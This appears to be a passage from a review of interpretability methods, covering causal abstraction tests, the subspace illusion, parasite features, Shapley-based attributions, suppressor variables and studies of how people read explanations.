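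One algorithm, which stores the whole of list a and does everything else in a single later step, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The second assumption seemed to hold, since 1.28 million random inputs all had different hidden states, but training had pushed many of those states close together. The smallest distance found between two inputs was about 0.085, and by the third layer it had shrunk to about 0.0003. A map trained on 1,000 examples scored over 99% on those examples, whereas one trained on 1.28 million never passed 55%. The map that the theorem guarantees was probably too complicated for the reversible network to represent, so a low score can come from the limits of the map as well as from a wrong algorithm.

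The second task was to complete a sentence with whichever of two names has appeared only once, which is the task the GPT-2 small circuit performs. The algorithm stores whether the names follow the pattern ABAB or ABBA, and uses this to choose between them. Sutter and colleagues tested four Pythia language models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest ever learn the task, yet the nonlinear map matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of all four. It also matched the algorithm to the trained versions of the two smallest, though less accurately.

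These scores came from new sentences, so the maps had not simply memorised their training examples, but the names in those sentences had appeared in training. When the team tested the 410-million-parameter model on names that were not in the map's training data, they could no longer find a match for the untrained version. The trained version still scored 100% with the nonlinear map and fairly high with a rotation. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names rather than an algorithm for the task.

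### Counting explanations in tiny networks

The problem also arises without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) matched variables directly with neurons in networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is 1. An algorithm can compute XOR as "at least one but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The team listed 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement.

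They searched in two directions. In the first, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its variables with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%. In the second, they started from circuits, which are parts of the network that give the right answers on their own, and looked for logic gates that fit the neurons in them.

| Search | Explanations of the XOR network | Median with 2 neurons per layer | Median with 5 neurons per layer |
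|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm first | 159, from only two algorithms | 8 | 3,700 |
| Circuit first | 45,543, from 85 circuits | 38 | 910,000 |

The medians come from repeating the experiment with other logic gates and random seeds. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the first search, and none had exactly one in the second. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

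These counts somewhat exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they differ only in which neurons run the same algorithm, but both could be true if the network stores a value twice. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from some added noise, so there is little evidence for choosing between explanations. It is more troubling that both algorithms they tried on the XOR network passed perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation would not help much, because many were about equally simple.

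Work from 2026 treats this non-uniqueness as a known property of the framework. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a given network and a given algorithm can be aligned in more than one way. According to *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026), even an exact match under interventions does not show where the network represents each variable. To show this, the researcher must also assign each variable its own block of the network.

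Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique. Classical mechanics has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Similarly, someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that passes the test, but finding out which algorithm the network runs requires a stricter test.

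### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that a swap can succeed by creating a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use. Their example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden neurons, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so only h₃ carries the number to the output. Suppose a researcher swaps the sum h₁ + h₂ and leaves h₁ − h₂ and h₃ unchanged.

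| Run | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Base after swapping h₁ + h₂ | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output becomes 5, as if the swap had replaced the stored number, but h₃ still contains 1. The sum differs between the two inputs only because of h₁, which has no effect on the output. The sum affects the output only through h₂, which is always 0 without a swap. Makelov and colleagues call the h₁ direction disconnected and the h₂ direction dormant.

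They argue that language models contain many such pairs of directions. In GPT-2 small, they found a direction that seemed to store a name's position, in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They do not reject the method altogether, because a direction they found elsewhere in the model passed further checks of its role.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) first object to the test for illusions. The test splits a direction into a part that doesn't affect the next layer and a part that does, then swaps only along the second part. If the effect on the output shrinks a lot, the original direction counts as an illusion. For h₃, the neuron that carries the number, the output rises only to 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly counts h₃ as an illusion.

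The same calculation gives 2.6 for h₁ + h₂, so the test rates the correct neuron as the worse of the two. According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales each part to length 1. Rescaling restores the output to 5 for both directions, so the test rejects neither, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the result for h₃ even worse. With or without rescaling, the test can't identify h₃ here, because with a single output the next layer reads only one direction. Language models have many outputs, so this example doesn't show that the test is useless for them.

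The second objection concerns the evidence from GPT-2. The supposedly illusory directions had an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.0% to 4.2%, although the model itself gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far the swap shifted the model's preference between the two names. Wu and colleagues regard an accuracy of 4% as a failure to find anything. That seems right if the claim is that the direction matches an algorithm's variable, but the low accuracy is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a swap can influence the output through a normally unused route.

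Researchers also disagree more fundamentally about what the network is doing. One can rewrite the output 2h₂ + h₃ as (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂) + h₃, which is x − x + x. On this reading, h₁ + h₂ does carry the number, and h₁ − h₂ cancels it. Wu and colleagues accept such readings as facts about the network, since linear algebra gives no reason to prefer one set of directions over another. Makelov and colleagues accept that the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but find it implausible that so many layers really contain pairs of signals that cancel perfectly. The algebra can't settle the disagreement, and the swap can't either, because it succeeds on both readings.

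### Are linear maps safe?

The usual way to avoid the triviality theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This is reasonable if the linear representation hypothesis is true, that is, if a network stores each concept in a linear subspace, such as a single direction, so that a weighted sum of neurons is enough to read it.

The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. Researchers have found language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix, and recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. Some defenders reply that the hypothesis allows features with several dimensions, and that a circle still lies in a flat plane. Sutter and colleagues point out that a method that assumes the hypothesis is a poor test of it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the rotation's score rose at about the time the model learned the task, which makes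 the rotation look more trustworthy than the nonlinear map. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally.

Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) begins with a language model that correctly writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. Suppose a direction s controls the verb, making it singular when s is negative and plural when s is positive. Now add a neuron g that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one, and has no effect on anything. For both "the man" and "the woman", s is −1.

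A linear map can rewrite these two numbers as z₁ = g and z₂ = s − g. For "the man", z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0. Copying z₁ = 1 from "the woman" and undoing the map gives s = z₁ + z₂ = 1, so the model writes "the man are". The swap suggests that gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural, although the model never uses g.

Sutter and colleagues call such a combination a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations. Both theorems also require the network to give the algorithm's answers without any swap, because copying from an input to itself changes nothing. The gender example fails this condition, since the model writes "is" after "the woman", so an ordinary accuracy test would expose it.

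Their second example is harder to dismiss, because the model does solve the task. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable. The team then let the map also apply any invertible linear function to only two of the rotated dimensions, and the copying worked well.

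They concluded that this variable was a parasite too. One direction separated sums that carry from sums that don't, while moving along a perpendicular direction changed the answer by ten. Removing both directions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. A model that relied on those two directions to carry should have got many more sums wrong. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the model might have compensated for the loss, so this is strong evidence but not proof.

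### What other restrictions assume

Researchers could allow nonlinear maps but penalise their complexity, instead of requiring linear ones. Whether a network matches an algorithm would then depend on the size of the penalty. With an eight-layer map, the 410-million-parameter Pythia model matched the name algorithm before training and at every stage of it. With a one-layer map, it matched only later in training, so the choice of map changes when the model appears to have acquired the algorithm. Limiting complexity assumes that networks store information in a form that is simple for the chosen kind of map, and researchers must still decide how much extra accuracy justifies another layer. Researchers who train probes have argued about this trade-off for years without agreeing.

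Testing the map on new inputs is a more promising restriction, because it exposed the untrained Pythia model without requiring linearity. But it did so only when the names were new, not when familiar names appeared in new sentences. The test assumes that a real mechanism would work for the new cases, which is plausible for names but less so for, say, another language. The test also doesn't rule out parasite features, since the carry variable worked on sums that the team had held back from training.

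A third safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores as high as the trained one, the high score probably comes from the map. This assumes that random weights do not already implement the algorithm, which is safe for most tasks. But this control can only show that a map is too flexible. The largest Pythia model scored close to 100% both before and after training, so the comparison does not support the algorithm, even though the trained model solves the task. The control would probably also miss the carry variable, because an untrained model has not learned a direction that changes answers by ten.

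These safeguards catch different errors, so using several is better than relying on one. None follows from the definition of causal abstraction, so researchers have to defend their choice of safeguards on other grounds, as they do with the choice of value function for Shapley values.

### Rules of inference

Some researchers now want to regulate the inference instead of the map. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on the history of neuroscience to propose five principles:

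1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as a neuron, a direction or a circuit, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that the network contains from information that it uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what it does.
4. Work out how the components depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across conditions, such as different training runs, and revise the first choice if necessary.

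A further principle applies to all five, that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it.

The third principle bears most directly on swapping. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing immediately when one brain region is silenced but eventually recover their song if that region is destroyed. The immediate effect comes partly from disturbing other regions, so it doesn't show that the silenced region produces the song. Similarly, a swap can change a network's output without showing that the network normally uses the swapped value.

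Hu and colleagues recommend stating what a component does and then predicting which other quantities should change and which should not. For the carry variable, a researcher could predict that removing it would cause errors only in sums that require a carry. Removing it caused errors in hardly any sums, so the prediction would have failed even though the swaps succeeded.

The principles are advice about which evidence to collect, and no theorem shows that an explanation following them is correct or unique. They don't specify how many predictions an explanation must get right, or what to do when two explanations get them all right. But they would require researchers to test a proposed algorithm in ways that the search for an alignment map did not optimise for, which makes it harder for a flexible map to pass by construction.

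## Tests and user studies of methods that satisfy the axioms

Researchers can check an alignment map by repeating their search on an untrained network. They can test a feature attribution in the same way, or train a network whose predictions depend on features they already know and see whether the method identifies them. Other researchers have studied how people use the attribution scores. When a method satisfies its axioms but misleads someone, the fault may lie in the axioms, in a choice they leave open (such as the baseline), or in what the person infers from the scores.

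### Randomised networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. An explanation of what a network has learned should change completely as the learning disappears. They also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got over 95% of the shuffled labels right, which it could do only by memorising them. They compared its explanations with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

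The plain gradient and Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions where a late layer's activity most raises the output, both passed, although neither satisfies completeness. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values at each layer, failed. Its pictures stayed the same even when every layer was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model.

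The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. The outline of a bird remained visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But when the team ranked pixels by signed score, the correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The team did not test SHAP.

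A linear model shows how both can happen. In such a model, the axioms make each pixel's score its weight times its change from the baseline. Suppose the baseline is black, and 80% of an image's pixels are black and the rest white. Every black pixel then scores zero, whatever its weight. If two models have unrelated random weights, the rank correlation between their scores is about 0.98 when signs are ignored and 0 when they are included. Pictures of the two models' scores both show the shape formed by the white pixels.

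The axioms require multiplying by the input, and a black baseline makes the background disappear. But the scores are correct for each model, and their signs differ between models. Viewers go wrong when they recognise the shape and conclude that the network has learned to recognise it too. Taimeskhanov and Garreau had this test in mind when they suggested that other methods satisfying the usual axioms could have the same faults as Gradient × Input.

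*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result also depends on the images. It uses images containing several objects, with one network trained to identify a shape and another to identify a digit. Guided Backpropagation passed the test on this task. Like the plain gradient, it highlighted whichever object determined the label, and its saliency maps looked different for a random network. A method that fails the original test on one dataset may therefore still depend on the model on another.

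### Planted features

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, built datasets in which a network has to use a planted feature to classify images accurately. They took photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and relabelled each one positive or negative by coin flip. They then altered every positive image by blurring it, changing its brightness, shifting its colours, adding noise or stamping a watermark on it. The bird no longer predicts the label, so a network that classifies over 95% of new images correctly must be relying on the alteration. A correct explanation should put nearly all its attribution in the area where the alteration can appear.

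Of 100 networks, 70 reached that accuracy. SHAP did best of the five methods tested, ahead of the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM and LIME. On average, 69% of its attribution fell in the right area, which covered 40% of the image, so a pixel inside the area got roughly three times as much attribution as one outside. But SHAP's performance varied widely with the kind of alteration. The methods also often detected a watermark better than its absence, even though its absence is just as good a reason for a negative label.

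The dummy axiom requires a score of zero for any pixel that the network ignores, so the axioms do not explain the missing 31%. Some of that attribution may be correct, because the bird could affect how confident the network is without changing its answers. The rest could come from the value function or from errors in estimating the Shapley values, and the experiment does not separate the two. The value function could matter a lot if, for example, the method represents a missing patch by a blurred one. Removing a patch that is already blurred would then hardly change the image, so the blur would get little credit.

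For watermarks, SHAP was clearly informative. Its attribution to the watermark rose as training made the network more accurate. It also fell when Zhou and colleagues made the bird useful again by keeping each original label with probability r instead of flipping a coin. They calculated what the Shapley axioms imply in this case by treating the watermark and the rest of the image as two players and accuracy as the winnings:

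1. With neither player, accuracy is 1/2. With the watermark, it is close to 1, whether or not the rest is present.
2. The rest of the image alone gives an accuracy of at most r.
3. The watermark therefore adds 1/2 if it comes first and at least 1 − r if it comes second, which averages at least 3/4 − r/2.
4. The total to divide is 1/2, so the watermark's share is at least 1.5 − r.

If r is 0.8, the watermark should get at least 70%. SHAP's scores followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other alterations. The scores did not have to follow it exactly, because SHAP divides the network's output for one image, not its accuracy.

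In Zhou and colleagues' study, the best explanations came from a network's design rather than from axioms. The researchers altered beer reviews so that only the choice between "a" and "the" revealed the label. Some language networks use attention weights to control how much each word contributes, and people often read these weights as explanations. The articles received 8.6% of the attention weight and made up 7.9% of the words. Other networks select a few words and classify the review from those alone. In the simplest test, nearly all of these networks selected the articles almost perfectly. When the reviews also contained irrelevant articles, the networks selected some of those too.

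### Watermarks that attract attention anyway

One of the best-known successes of attributions also involves a watermark. Layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's mark in pictures of horses, and researchers found that the mark was much more common in one class than in the other. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) asked whether the method would have highlighted the mark even without this difference.

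They trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs. In one version of the data, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In a second version, it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. Networks trained on the first version clearly relied on the watermark. They ranked a random dog above a random cat 92% of the time on similar data, but only 79% of the time when the watermark was equally common on both.

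The attributions hardly reflected this difference. When a watermark was present, its area got about twice the average attribution per pixel, whichever version the network had trained on. For Integrated Gradients, the presence of the watermark explained 64% of the variation in that area's relative attribution. In a comparison of the two versions that contained the watermark, whether it had been informative during training explained only 2%. The figures for Gradient SHAP, which uses gradients to approximate Shapley values, were 63% and 2%.

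Not all of this is error, because a network can react to a watermark it has never seen. The networks trained without watermarks ranked dogs above cats 90% of the time on clean photographs, but 87% of the time when half the photographs had a watermark. The 2% is more damaging, because one group of networks depended heavily on the watermark and another did not, yet the attributions barely differed between them. This fits the near-chance results Bilodeau and colleagues found when they used attributions to look for spurious features.

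Clark and colleagues then reversed the colour code, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks on the same pictures. Gradient SHAP now gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was there than when it was not. Integrated Gradients did the same for the networks that had seen watermarks in training. The reason is probably the baseline, which the axioms do not specify. An image of zeros is black under the usual code and white under the reversed one, so brightening an area moves it away from the baseline in the first case and towards it in the second.

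SHAP's success in the bird experiment is hard to explain by the watermark's salience, because attribution to the watermark rose during training while its appearance stayed the same. Integrated Gradients also had a convincing success when it helped researchers find a fault in a molecule classifier, because they traced the fault to the network's design instead of trusting the scores.

### Suppressor variables

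In these experiments, a feature that the network doesn't need should get little attribution. It is harder to say what should happen to a feature that the network needs but that reveals nothing about the target by itself. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a simple case. The target is z, and a measurement of it contains unrelated noise n, so that x₁ = z + n. A second feature records only the noise, x₂ = n. The best model subtracts one from the other:

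f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = z

The feature x₂ is called a suppressor variable. It does not help predict z on its own, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x₁. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model may use age to determine whether a reading is unusual for a patient's age.

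The table gives the scores at (3, 1), where the model returns 2. The variables z and n are assumed to be independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 3 | −1 |
| Interventional Shapley value | 3 | −1 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| Pattern | 1 | 0 |

Pattern, which Haufe had proposed earlier, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. It gives x₂ a score of zero because the output is z, which is unrelated to n. Wilming and colleagues found that LIME and counterfactual explanations also give weight to suppressors. Their printed formula for Integrated Gradients contains an error. It would give scores of 4.5 and −0.5 here, which sum to 4, but completeness requires a sum of 2.

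If −1 is a fault, the fault is in the axioms, because they again make the score equal to the weight times the change from the baseline. This score is zero only if the baseline has the same noise as the explained input. The conditional value function does not satisfy the dummy axiom for the model, but it still gives x₂ credit, now with the opposite sign.

Haufe and colleagues want a method to give a feature a nonzero score only if the feature is statistically associated with the target, which they call the statistical association property. No method can check this property from the model alone. Suppose another model also computes x₁ − x₂, but x₁ is a household's income, x₂ is its spending, which is unrelated to its income, and the target is its savings. Spending is associated with savings, so a score of −1 for x₂ would satisfy the property. The function and the input can be the same as in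 the earlier example, even though the data differ.

### Defining a correct explanation first

Haufe and colleagues blame this problem on researchers typically designing an algorithm before looking for uses, so that the algorithm ends up defining what it is supposed to find. They regard axioms such as Sensitivity as useful sanity checks, but not as a definition of when an explanation is correct for a given purpose. They propose that researchers first work out what users need to know and turn it into a formal problem. Researchers would then design a method, analyse it mathematically and test it on data with a known answer, leaving improvements such as robustness until last.

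The obvious objection is that the model does use x₂, and without it every prediction would be wrong by n. The score of −1 is therefore what Chen and colleagues call true to the model. It can also be true to the data in one sense, because x₂ is informative once x₁ is known. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) distinguishes this conditional association from an unconditional one and notes that people who train predictive models often care about the conditional kind.

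Haufe and colleagues concede that most attribution methods aim to find the features a model uses, and that developers may need this information to remove unused ones. They reply that the output, z, is independent of x₂, which makes it unclear what "using" the feature means. For example, if a hiring model gives weight to a protected attribute, an auditor needs to know whether the model is exploiting the attribute or removing its influence from another feature.

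This is a good reason to say more than "the model uses x₂", but not a reason to call −1 incorrect. The statistical association property also has a serious drawback, which Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, acknowledge. Suppose two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. Neither feature alone is associated with the target, so the property requires zero for both, although together they determine it. (The paper prints this example with values of 0 and 1, for which each feature is associated with the target.)

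Martin and Haufe therefore keep combinations of features but change how the value function treats them. In their main example, a doctor uses blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. Each gram of carbohydrate raises the expected reading by 0.4, and diabetes raises it by 40. A diabetic who ate nothing and a healthy person who ate 100 grams would both have an expected reading of 125. For a given reading, a large breakfast makes diabetes less likely, so conditional Shapley values tend to be negative for large breakfasts. A reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

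Their version scores breakfast by what it would reveal about diabetes if someone set the glucose reading by hand. The reading would then depend on neither breakfast nor diabetes, so breakfast would reveal nothing and gets a score of zero. But the method requires a causal graph, and from a score of zero the doctor would not learn that the model needs information about breakfast. The conditional score was also right about the prediction, and the mistake was to read it as the effect of eating.

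Nobody knows how often suppressors mislead people in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) says their effect is hard to estimate and likely to vary between fields, and recommends simulations with realistic data for each application.

### What people infer from the scores

An explanation that correctly answers a precise question can still mislead someone who has a different question in mind. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people were especially likely to misread explanations that were easy to understand, such as feature importance scores, because they inferred information the explanations did not contain. Participants' confidence was well calibrated about what an explanation did state, but they were overconfident when they misread it.

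Training in data science does not prevent this. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 as they looked for common problems in data and models. They used either the SHAP software or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) reports Kaur and colleagues' finding that data scientists often misused the tools and trusted the results too much. The finding applies to both tools, and the fault lies mainly in the readers' inferences. Completeness guarantees that the scores for a prediction add up, even when the model is badly flawed. Readers also have to consider the developer's motives because, as Kumar and colleagues explain, people can build models that make such explanations look innocent.

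The same limitation may explain why SHAP often fails to help people check individual cases. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, asked people to judge whether a classifier's alerts were correct. The explanations affected how they reasoned but made no significant difference to their performance, and the model's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence. A SHAP explanation gives no independent evidence that the model's output is right, though it can help a reviewer who has information the model lacks, such as that a recorded income is false.

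The 2026 study of fraud reviews by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues supports the same conclusion, since some explanations raised confidence without improving accuracy. It also found that the standard numerical tests of explanations poorly predicted how clear people found them or how confident they felt. A developer who uses those tests to choose an explanation may therefore not get the one that people find clearest. Clarity is also a doubtful goal if it leads reviewers to accept the model's mistakes.

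### When explanations do help

Some studies find that explanations improve decisions, but the explanations are not necessarily correct. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive texts with help from an AI system. Highlighting words with LIME improved their accuracy, but so did showing them similar examples or highlighting words at random. Without the random control, researchers could easily have credited LIME's choice of words for the whole improvement.

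*MorphoSHAP* (2026) introduces a Shapley-based method for images and tests it with 43 people and 150 photographs. Participants saw only the regions that a method had highlighted and guessed what the image classifier had detected. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP and 81.6% with PartitionSHAP, an earlier Shapley-based method. Satisfying the Shapley axioms therefore did not ensure the most accurate guesses. Participants chose MorphoSHAP as the best explanation in 60.1% of trials, even though they guessed more accurately with Grad-CAM.

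The task also rewards a method for highlighting recognisable objects. If a network identified horses by a photographer's watermark, a correct explanation would highlight the watermark, and most people would guess wrongly. Zhou and colleagues' datasets avoid this problem because the correct region is known, but they don't test whether a person would draw the right conclusion from seeing that region.

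*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) separates whether an explanation reflects the model correctly from whether it helps people understand the model better. The axioms concern only the first question. The paper describes the earlier evidence as mixed. In several studies, explanations made people rely more on an AI system whether or not it was right, while in others they reduced this over-reliance and improved decisions.
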